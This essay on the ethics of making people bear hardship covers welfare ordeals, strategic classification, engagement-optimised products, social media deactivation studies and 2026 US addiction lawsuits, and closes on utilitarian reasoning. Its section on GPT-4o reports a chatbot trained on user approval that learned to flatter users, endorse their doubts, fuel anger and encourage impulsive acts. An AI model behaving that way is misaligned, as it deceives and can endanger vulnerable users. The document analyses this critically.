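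Need can make people less able to endure an ordeal. Zeckhauser cites a Canadian study of patients waiting for treatment of eating disorders. Longer waits made them more likely to drop out, and some of those with the riskiest medical histories missed treatment as a result. Heinrich's lecture on ordeals in public programmes, *Bad bets, bad apples, or bad policy*, describes a growing consensus that such ordeals are hardest to bear for those most in need. The Indonesian trip is an exception, though even there adding distance did not improve the sorting.

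### Is the burden fair?

The journal *Economics and Philosophy* devoted a symposium to the ethics of ordeals in 2021. Hausman (2020), in *Ordeals, inequalities, moral hazard and non-monetary incentives in health care*, argues that making patients pay part of the bill reduces wasteful use of care but increases inequality. He regards ordeals as a feasible alternative, though not a complete solution.

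Zeckhauser illustrates the point with a clinic that wants to treat poor people who are seriously ill. If it charges the market price, its patients will be middle-class, including those who are barely ill. If it is free but has a long queue, mildly ill people of both classes stay away, and the seriously ill who can afford it pay for quicker treatment elsewhere, so the remaining patients are the seriously ill poor people the clinic wants to treat. A review in Jotwell makes the related argument that rich and poor people both have 24 hours in a day and can be in only one place at a time.

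People do not all have the same amount of free time. Rose (2020), in *Rationing with time*, argues that time-consuming ordeals reduce and constrain people's free time, and can deepen disadvantages they already have. A three-hour queue takes a tenth of the free time of someone with thirty spare hours a week, and more than half that of someone with five. Eyal and Herlitz explain that Rose holds that people have legitimate claims to free time, so taking it may violate a right. An office can check a claimant's income and waive a fee, but it has no record of her spare time and cannot give back an afternoon. Rose concludes that this should make governments hesitate before they ration with time, not that they must never do it.

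Zeckhauser accepts part of this. He notes that an ordeal may reduce poor people's welfare much more than rich people's, and wants any assessment to measure the burden on the people who bear it, instead of the burden a typical middle-class person would feel. But that requires the information Rose says offices lack.

Ordeals can also fall on people other than the claimant. Eyal and Herlitz observe that if a health service puts its specialists far from the centre of town, elderly patients may expect their wives and daughters to drive them. This is unfair to the drivers and defeats the ordeal's purpose, because a patient who gets a lift has shown little about how much she needs the appointment. *Ordeals, women and gender justice* (2020) argues that some ordeals are especially likely to set back women's free time, health and access to care. It also finds a conflict among women, since an ordeal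 that protects the worse-off may reduce equality of opportunity for those who are better off. On Eyal and Herlitz's account, the paper recommends designing ordeals to benefit the worse-off.

Other objections concern the kind of burden rather than its size or distribution. A doctor told Zeckhauser about homeless alcoholics who pretended to be unconscious in the street so that a New York hospital would give them a bed and food for a few days. To deter faking, interns scratched the patients' breastbones with a hypodermic needle, which was evidently very painful. Zeckhauser himself calls this ordeal gruesome and ethically problematic. Eyal and Herlitz think it clearly wrong to impose physical pain as a condition of receiving a benefit, and point out that a health system comes close to doing so when it makes a patient in pain wait months for a specialist to test her need.

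Humiliation raises a similar problem. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example of an ordeal was work that unemployed people must do in return for support, whatever their hopes or talents. Critics of such schemes consider them humiliating, particularly when the claimants are already entitled to the money. If the critics are right, better targeting does not justify the humiliation, just as a larger total does not justify violating a side constraint. Even someone willing to weigh humiliation against health needs a way to compare them. The comparison of 89 with 55 depends on putting everything at stake on one scale. Herlitz (2020) examines how the costs and benefits of an ordeal may relate when they belong to different kinds of value.

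Defenders can respond by proposing a less wasteful ordeal. Zeckhauser suggests that a clinic could ask patients for hours of volunteering, which benefit other people, or that a surgeon could require back patients to do a long course of exercises before an expensive operation. Volunteering as a condition of treatment looks rather like the compulsory work that critics reject. The exercises are easier to defend because they help the patient, and the patients most willing to persist are probably those in the most pain.

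Eyal and Herlitz consider a more radical way to reduce the waste, which they name after Willy Wonka, the chocolate maker in Roald Dahl's story. A clinic tells a patient that she must wait six months to see a specialist. When she agrees, the clinic says her willingness has proved her need and lets her in at once.

The trick stops working once people know about it. Suppose everyone in the original case knows that the office cancels the ordeal half of the time. The expected burden falls from 11 to 5.5, so the person who values the transfer at 10 will claim it too. To deter her, the office would have to double the ordeal, which returns the average burden to 11. The saving therefore depends on deceiving claimants, unless they dread the ordeal more than it turns out to hurt. Eyal and Herlitz suggest that this may be true of minor embarrassments.

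Zeckhauser's broader reply is that critics compare ordeals with an unlimited supply of care, when in fact someone has to decide who gets a heavily subsidised service. A panel working from medical records cannot see how much pain a patient is in. This supports using ordeals where need is hidden and varies widely among claimants. It does not justify them in an office that could find out what it needs to know from its own files.

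### What proof costs people who qualify

Lenders, employers and universities test merit more often than need, and they rely on evidence that applicants can alter. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* mentions that even creditworthy Americans open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period to raise their scores. The paper studies this kind of gaming, which changes the evidence about a person without making her more likely to repay. An institution can protect itself by demanding stronger evidence.

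In the paper's model, an applicant has features x, such as a credit record, and she either qualifies (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The institution publishes a rule f that accepts some features and rejects others. Changing one's features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), on a scale where acceptance is worth 1, so an applicant will spend at most 1 to get in. Her individual burden is the cost of the cheapest change that would secure acceptance:

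b(x) = the minimum of c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts.

The social burden is the average of this cost among people who qualify:

B(f) = E[b(x) | y = 1].

It measures what qualified people would have to pay, including those who decide that the price is too high and give up.

The theorem assumes that each set of features corresponds to some likelihood that a person with those features qualifies. It also assumes that applicants can lower their apparent likelihood of qualifying at no cost, and that raising it costs more the further they have to go. The institution expects applicants to know the rule and to respond in whatever way is best for them.

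Under these assumptions, any rule works like a threshold on that likelihood, because applicants who need to change their features move only to the acceptable point that is easiest to reach. If nobody could game the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, which accepts people who are at least as likely to qualify as not. When people can game it, lowering the threshold only lets in more people who probably do not qualify, so any improvement in accuracy must come from raising it. Raising it moves some qualified people further from acceptance and brings nobody closer, so any gain in accuracy over a threshold of 0.5 increases the social burden.

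Suppose four loan applicants have features that give them repayment likelihoods of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and all but the applicant at 0.4 will in fact repay. Suppose also that raising one's likelihood by 0.1 imposes a burden of 0.5, or half of what the loan is worth to an applicant.

With the threshold at 0.5, the three creditworthy applicants already qualify, so the social burden is zero. But the fourth applicant, who is not creditworthy, reaches the threshold at a cost of 0.5, and the lender makes a bad loan. With the threshold at 0.7, reaching it would cost her 1.5, more than the loan's value of 1, so she gives up and the lender makes no mistakes. The creditworthy applicants now have distances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to cover, at costs of 1, 0.5 and 0. The one who started at 0.5 spends as much as the loan is worth to her, and the social burden, which is the average of the three costs, rises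 to 0.5.

When people can game the evidence, a demand for proof works partly as an ordeal. The higher standard has not made any applicant more creditworthy. The lender has learned who would repay, but only because one applicant found the standard too burdensome to meet.

A threshold just above 0.6 would be as accurate as 0.7 here. At 0.61, the fourth applicant would have to pay 1.05, so she would still give up, but the social burden would be only 0.2. A lender that maximises accuracy alone has no reason to prefer 0.61, because its objective function gives both thresholds the same score.

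In larger populations, choosing a threshold usually means sacrificing some accuracy. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* recommends that institutions consider the whole range between the threshold that ignores gaming and the one that guards against it most accurately. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid organisation should not put victims through great effort to prove their need, but false claims use up supplies that other victims could have had, so the paper suggests a threshold in between. It also gives the example of a university that stops requiring a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and does little to improve admissions.

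### Unequal burdens, and credit scores

The burden can differ between groups even when their members are equally qualified. If one group has the same likelihoods as another but finds it twice as hard to change its features, its social burden is twice as large. In the lending case, the burdens are 1 and 0.5, whereas both were zero at the original threshold. The paper calls this difference the social gap and proves that it never shrinks as the threshold rises. A gap also arises when qualified people in one group tend to look less qualified. Non-native speakers, for instance, may make grammatical errors in a job application that an employer mistakes for carelessness.

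To illustrate, the researchers used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically offer their prime rate to borrowers who score 58 or above. The researchers counted borrowers as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late with a payment on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that each extra point is equally hard to obtain, the researchers calculated both groups' burdens at every threshold. The gap between the burdens grew as the threshold rose, and it grew faster when they assumed that points were harder for black borrowers to obtain.

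The researchers observed the difference in scores, but they assumed how much it takes to raise a score by a point and did not observe anyone trying to do so. The study therefore gives good reason to expect that a stricter threshold would burden creditworthy black borrowers more, but it does not show how large the extra burden would be in money or time.

The paper describes concurrent research in which subsidizing disadvantaged applicants, who face higher costs, could leave everyone worse off. This might happen, for example, if the subsidy helps both applicants who will repay and those who will not, and the lender responds by raising its threshold for all applicants.

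Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) later showed, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, that the usual assumption of perfectly informed, perfectly calculating applicants leads to the highest social burden within a broad class of assumptions about their behaviour. A lender that expects every weak applicant to game its rule expertly will set a very high threshold. If many of them would not have tried, the lender has burdened creditworthy people to prevent gaming that would not have happened.

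*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* also leaves out effort that improves people. An applicant who pays off her debts to raise her score may become a safer borrower, and the paper accepts that a rule that encourages this could justify some burden on those who already qualify. But the applicant at 0.5 would have repaid anyway, and she still bears the burden of meeting the rule, while the people who gain most from it are those who would otherwise have defaulted.

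## Hardship as a by-product of the measure being optimised

A video service wants its viewers to enjoy themselves, but it cannot observe enjoyment, so it counts the minutes they watch. Suppose it tries a feature that starts the next video automatically, and average viewing rises from 30 minutes a day to 40. Suppose also that each of the first 30 minutes adds one unit to a viewer's welfare, and each of the extra ten subtracts two because she loses sleep. The service's score rises by a third, while her welfare falls from 30 units to 10.

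Viewers could end up tired without anyone at the service intending it. The staff compared two versions and kept the one with the higher score. The score would have risen by the same amount if better recommendations had given viewers ten more minutes that they enjoyed. A service that runs hundreds of these comparisons will keep both helpful and harmful changes. Once it has made the obvious improvements, more of the remaining gains may come from harmful changes.

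Companies use the term engagement for measures such as time spent, the number of visits and the share of users who come back the next day. The usual defence of engagement as a proxy is that people are free to leave, so those who return must be getting something from the service. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it infers what people want from what they do.

### Why people use what they wish did not exist

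The tired viewer is a counterexample if more self-control would have led her to stop at 30 minutes. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a different failure, which can happen even to people with perfect self-control. A platform can make life worse for people who stay off it, and they may then join to avoid that loss.

Take a student whose welfare is 0 if a platform does not exist. Once most of her classmates use it, staying off leaves her at −5, because she misses news and invitations. Joining leaves her at −2. She joins, and she would refuse to leave for less than the equivalent of 3 units, so by the usual measure the platform benefits her. But she would be 2 units better off if it had never existed. In general,

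value of the platform's existence to a user = value of using it while others do + welfare of a non-user,

which in her case is 3 + (−5) = −2. The usual measure leaves out the last term.

A company that maximises use can exploit that term. If it sends absent students reminders of what their friends are doing without them, the value of staying off might fall to −7. The student now gains 5 units instead of 3 by using the platform, so she is less likely to leave, although using it is no better than before. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a real feature that may work this way. iPhones show messages from other iPhones in blue and those from Android phones in green, which may sell iPhones by attaching a stigma to not having one.

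To measure both values, the researchers recruited more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 and asked them to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had no reason to exaggerate, because the researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to a student whose answers implied that she would accept it. They asked about three situations.

| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
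|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the other students stay | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| She leaves after the other participants have also had an offer to leave | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| All participating students at her university leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the first situation, about nine users in ten wanted payment. In the third, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. The share was higher among non-users, with 83 per cent willing to pay for a campus without TikTok and 56 per cent for one without Instagram (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). Users who wanted a shutdown most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

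Whether these platforms harm their users therefore depends on the baseline. Most users are better off than they would be if they left while everyone else stayed, but many are worse off than they would be if the platforms did not exist.

The exact share is uncertain. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes. This question gives a higher figure for Instagram, while the other method gives a higher one for TikTok. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Students also had to imagine a shutdown that they did not fully expect. On average, they put the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45 per cent.

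Students might also have answered this way because they dislike technology companies or seeing others on their phones. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with map apps, which should not make non-users feel left out. Students valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed large and positive, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. General distaste may therefore explain part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram, but probably not why students went from wanting to be paid to offering to pay.

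### What happens when people stop

Willingness to pay is still a judgement about welfare that people make in advance. Another approach is to pay some users to leave and ask them afterwards how they feel. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. Before the 2020 American presidential election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

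The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off for six weeks. The others, the control group, received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison concerns the remaining five. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

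Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The statistical evidence for the Facebook effect is strong. The Instagram effect is statistically significant when tested alone, but it doesn't meet the threshold the team set in advance after correcting for the many other outcomes they examined.

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Averaged over the two platforms and the three feelings, the change equals about four people in a hundred moving one step up the scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 on average, so leaving Facebook did about 22 per cent as much and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent. (The paper's text gives these two percentages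 in the opposite order.) The weighted average effect in seven earlier, much smaller experiments was 0.11.

The average effect can be small even when the effect on a few people is large. If leaving Facebook improved the index by 1.2 for one user in twenty and did nothing for the rest, the average would also be 0.060. Allcott and colleagues looked for groups with larger effects. They found no clear difference between heavy and light users, or between people who had started out in better and worse moods. For Instagram, the largest effect was among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, while the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35. The team had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need further testing.

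The experiment could understate the harm. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The results therefore mostly compare one app with other apps, some of which also compete for attention. Participants also left while their friends stayed, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that people have the most to lose by leaving in that situation. If everyone had left together, the improvement might have been larger.

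Other features limit how far the results apply in either direction. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited completed the study, everyone knew whether they had left, and the weeks before an election are unusual. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

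The experiment also removed the whole platform, including messages from friends and other things people value, and left the ranking of posts unchanged for those who remained. It estimates how these platforms affected their users' mood in 2020, but it cannot separate the effect of maximising engagement from the effect of having a platform at all. To separate them, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same service optimised for different objectives.

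### A chatbot that learned to flatter

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, comes closer to such a comparison, though nobody designed it as one. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If users approve of 60 per cent of frank answers and 70 per cent of flattering ones, a signal based on their approval will push the model towards flattery, even if no user asked to be misled.

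OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

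OpenAI states that its automated evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and it now describes that decision as "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

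A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. It reports that the company tested several candidates and that a version staff called HH won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it mentions neither HH nor daily return.

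The accounts also differ about how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user. Three employees told them that the team set up an internal channel to discuss this as sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, the company had a more specific warning than it acknowledged.

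The accounts also differ on the remedy. OpenAI says the version it restored has "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was a March version called GG, and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was including it when he complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. They say OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

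The case is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce answers that leave users worse off, since OpenAI itself traces the change to its reward signals. It is weaker evidence about how much harm followed. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, and the list of cases does not show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

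A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

### The American cases of 2026

Courts in the United States have begun to consider whether social media companies are responsible for harm to young users. A 1996 federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have based their claims on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

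The first of these claims by an individual to reach a jury in Los Angeles came from K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). It held Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million. Half of the total was compensatory and half punitive.

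The companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict. They argued that the claim was really about content, which the 1996 law and the constitutional right to free speech protect. She refused in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features caused the harm regardless of what content K.G.M. saw. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in July Meta filed a notice of appeal and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

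A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case brought by the state and set a penalty of $375 million. The Los Angeles Times describes the New Mexico verdict as a finding that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* emphasises the finding that Meta misled teenagers about the platforms' safety. Meta said it would appeal. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, but that case concerned what the company had told Facebook users about privacy and hate speech.

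In August, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) values the agreements at up to $18 billion and says Meta agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

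Jury selection began in late October for a second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with S.J. first and with K.D.B. a few days later, on 30 October. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. That left K.G.M.'s case as the only one in Los Angeles to have reached a verdict.

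The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and say they have acted to make the platforms safe. After the K.G.M. verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that no single app could explain it. This is a weaker objection to the verdict than it sounds, because the jury had to find only that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not that Instagram was the only cause. Family, school, illness and other apps could also have contributed.

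But the verdict concerns one person, not users in general. In a civil case, a jury decides which side's account is more likely on the evidence presented. Judge Kuhl ruled on whether there was enough evidence to support the jury's findings, without making her own estimate. The verdict is also consistent with the small average effects that Allcott and colleagues measured. They studied adults who stayed off one platform for a few weeks, whereas K.G.M.'s claim was about years of use from childhood. A platform could have seriously harmed her and still have little effect on the average adult's mood.

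A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict because no jury decides the case. Sources close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company settled the October case for business reasons. A settlement caps the cost of lawyers and damages, and keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. A company might accept one whether it expected to win or knew it was at fault. Even $18 billion is a poor guide to how much harm Meta caused, since the sum also reflects what the company stood to lose in court.

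### Keeping the objective after learning of the harm

Consider again the clinic that scores itself on patients seen per hour. As long as its managers do not know that short consultations make some patients come back three times, those patients can complain only that nobody checked. Suppose the managers then read the figures and keep the score. Each patient loses as much time as before, but the managers have now decided that she should lose it. They can no longer plead ignorance, and they owe her a reason. (Whether it helps that they foresee her extra visits without intending them is a dispute among theorists of rights.)

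American law makes a similar distinction, basing compensation on the harm and punitive damages on the state of mind of those who caused it. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiff's side, quotes Judge Kuhl's ruling that the evidence supported a finding of "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. If Meta had known nothing, K.G.M.'s injury would have been the same, but she would have had a much weaker claim to the $3 million in punitive damages.

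Continuing a practice known to cause harm is not always wrong. A surgeon may be right to offer an operation that she knows kills one patient in a hundred, if her patients would do worse without it and no safer operation exists. OpenAI could defend its return to GG similarly, since better mathematics and coding are real benefits. This defence is incomplete because the surgeon's patients take the risk for their own benefit, whereas the people who gained most from GG's coding were not necessarily those endangered by its flattery. OpenAI also had earlier versions to go back to, so it would have to argue that the ability lost by doing so mattered more than GG's added risk.

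A company can also keep the objective and add protections. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's next default model, released in August 2025, validated users less and handled signs of distress better. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year. Having more users does not necessarily mean more harm, because people may come back when a product improves. But the company still had a reason to favour whatever brought people back, and its protections covered only problems somebody had thought to test for. A Stanford psychiatrist who studied the new model praised its advice but found it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its protections more reliable in long conversations.

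OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson said the company looks at whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is the revealed-preference argument again, and it is least reliable when a company already has evidence that some people return for reasons that are bad for them. The company would then need evidence of benefit that doesn't depend on whether users return. It could pay a random group of users to stop for a few weeks and ask them how they feel, as Meta's researchers helped to do in 2020.

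## How utilitarianism weighs the harm

Utilitarians judge a design by the total welfare they expect it to produce. Their argument for making one person bear hardship for the sake of others has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A choice is right if and only if no alternative has a greater expected total of welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally.
2. A single scale can measure both one person's loss and another person's gain.
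3. Imposing the hardship has a greater expected total than leaving the person alone.
4. No other option open to the designer has a greater expected total than imposing it.
5. So it is right to impose the hardship.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and utilitarianism often requires imposing the hardship rather than just permitting it. If sending the first driver down the untested road has a higher expected total than anything else the navigation service could do, then on this view the service acts wrongly by sparing her, because it gives up an expected net saving of 1,988 minutes.

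### When later gains exceed the first loss

Let L be the first user's expected loss, n the number of later users, p the chance that the untested option turns out better, and g the amount each later user then gains. If the option turns out worse, the later users avoid it and lose nothing. Together they can therefore expect to gain n × p × g, and exploring raises the expected total when

n × p × g > L, or equivalently n > L / (p × g).

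For the commuters, L is 10 minutes, p is 0.2 and g is 10 minutes, so n must be greater than 5. A road with 999 later drivers easily meets this condition. A farm track that only four more people will ever use does not, because those four expect to save a total of eight minutes and the first driver expects to lose ten.

With enough users, the condition justifies experiments that are very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a road has one chance in a thousand of saving a minute and otherwise takes an extra hour. The first driver expects to lose about 60 minutes, which the expected savings of about 60,000 later drivers would offset. In the model that Bahar and colleagues use, where one trial permanently reveals an option's value, the best policy for a large enough population is to try every option once and then use the best one. This policy very probably gives the first few users inferior options.

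The condition compares exploring only with doing nothing, but there may be a less burdensome way to learn. Suppose a parcel driver has to use the new road anyway and would report her time in return for something worth three minutes of a commuter's time. All thousand commuters then benefit from the result, and the expected net saving is 1,997 minutes. Sending a commuter is still better than doing nothing, but it is now wrong because asking the parcel driver is better. Sometimes the information requires no sacrifice, as when users vary enough for a greedy algorithm to learn without exploring. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that the data the greedy algorithm collects in such cases is enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm. A utilitarian then has little reason to burden anyone to learn more.

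The more serious the loss, the more later users are needed to justify it. In the medical version of the example, suppose the new drug adds one unit to each patient's welfare if it works, and the lasting injury reduces welfare by 300. The first patient's expected loss is 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 1 = 239.8 units, while each later patient expects to gain 0.2. Justifying the first dose takes 1,200 later patients, so a utilitarian would refuse with a thousand patients and go ahead with two thousand. Some finite number of later patients is always enough, however bad the injury, and contractualists find this hard to accept.

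Google has run a real trial with a similar structure, though to spread traffic rather than to learn about roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested stretches of road in each of 10 American cities, alternating daily with its usual routes. Fewer than 2 per cent of trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35 per cent on all the affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic.

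On a 20-minute trip, 0.35 per cent is just over four seconds. If 98 of every 100 drivers gained that much, they would save about seven minutes in total, so the scheme would break even if the other two lost nearly three and a half minutes each. They probably lost less, since Google chose alternatives with similar travel times. But a utilitarian would need a separate figure for the diverted drivers' loss, and Arora and Kreidieh don't give one.

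### What the designer has to know

Minutes are only a proxy for welfare. Arriving fifteen minutes late might make one driver miss a cup of coffee and another miss a job interview. Adding up welfare requires comparing such losses between people, and some economists have denied that this is possible because nobody has direct access to another person's mind.

The economist John Harsanyi, a well-known modern defender of utilitarianism, thought critics exaggerated the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which of his friends would enjoy it most. People make such comparisons all the time. He accepts that they often make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. A utilitarian also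 needs to compare only gains and losses, such as how much each friend would gain from the concert, and not how happy each friend is overall.

This is a fair defence of the common scale, but it is of little help to a designer whose users differ greatly from her. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* adds that Harsanyi's version of the theory also requires information about probabilities, which people often lack, and that it may be impossible to get all the information it needs.

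Sometimes a rough estimate of the chance that the new road is fast is enough to decide whether to explore. If p is that chance, the first driver's expected loss is 15 − 25p minutes, and 999 later drivers together expect to save 9,990p minutes. Exploring is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.0015, so the designer doesn't need to know whether p is 0.2 or 0.02. With only nine later drivers, p has to be above about 0.13, and a designer who can't tell 0.1 from 0.2 doesn't know whether to explore.

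### A gain to the system

Designers often describe the benefit of an experiment as a benefit to the system. In *Uberland*, quoted in an article published by urbanNext, the anthropologist Alex Rosenblat reports that navigation apps sometimes send drivers on slower routes, without their knowledge, to gather data that will "benefit the system as a whole". On a utilitarian view, this phrase can only mean benefits to people or other beings with welfare, because information and performance have no value of their own.

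To a utilitarian, information and accuracy are valuable only when they benefit someone. If the council were going to close the new road tonight, the first driver would discover the same fact by driving it this morning, but nobody could use what she learned, so her ten minutes would do no good. Of the lender's two equally accurate thresholds in the earlier example, a utilitarian would choose 0.61 over 0.7 because the higher one causes applicants extra trouble that benefits nobody.

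Utilitarians count the owner's profits because shareholders and employees have welfare too, and a gain in their welfare matters as much as an equal gain in a user's. But many of the owner's gains are only transfers. When a subscription company keeps $10 from a customer who cannot find the cancellation form, she loses the $10 that the company gains. Total welfare falls by the amount of her annoyance, and by more if the money would have done more good for her than for the shareholders.

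### If the system had welfare of its own

The calculation would change if the system had welfare of its own. In 1974 Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more welfare from any resource than anyone else does. If an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred, a utilitarian must give the monster the apple, and the next one, until everyone else has nothing to spare. A system with a much smaller capacity for pleasure could still justify hardship. If completing its map gave the navigation service as much pleasure as a commuter gets from saving 11 minutes, it could rightly send someone down the new road even if nobody would ever drive there again.

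Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than a very good human one, so our reactions to the utility monster are poor evidence. This reply works against Nozick's version but not against the milder one, since we can easily imagine a pleasure worth 11 minutes.

Utilitarians can also reply that rival theories face their own versions of the utility monster. If we gave absolute priority to the worst-off person, a being that is always miserable and gains only a tiny amount from each resource would receive everything until the rest of us were nearly as miserable. Alternatively, utilitarians can accept utilitarianism's conclusion and argue that if a being really would gain more from the apple than anyone else, refusing to give it the apple is a prejudice in favour of ourselves.

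The owner of an ordinary navigation service can't use this argument to justify hardship, because the owner has no good evidence that the service enjoys anything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could one day turn resources into welfare much more efficiently than people do. For such minds, whether their welfare could outweigh the hardship they impose on people would be a practical question.

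### An equal chance of being anyone

So far the argument has assumed that a better total makes a choice right. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on each person but did not explain why they should add them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, find that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare did not explain this either, and credit Harsanyi with doing so. His argument from equal chances, first published in 1953, has five premises.

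1. The moral point of view gives equal weight to everyone's interests.
2. A person takes this point of view if she chooses in her own interest while believing that she has an equal chance of being anyone the choice affects.
3. If she is rational, she maximises expected utility. She gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest sum.
4. When she considers being a particular person, she ranks risks by how good they are for that person, and this ranking also follows expected utility theory.
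5. The numbers that represent these rankings measure welfare.

She therefore prefers the option with the highest average welfare, which also has the highest total if the number of people is fixed. A commuter who might be any of the thousand has one chance in a thousand of being the first driver. If the service explores, her expected trip takes 28.012 minutes instead of 30, so she wants it to explore.

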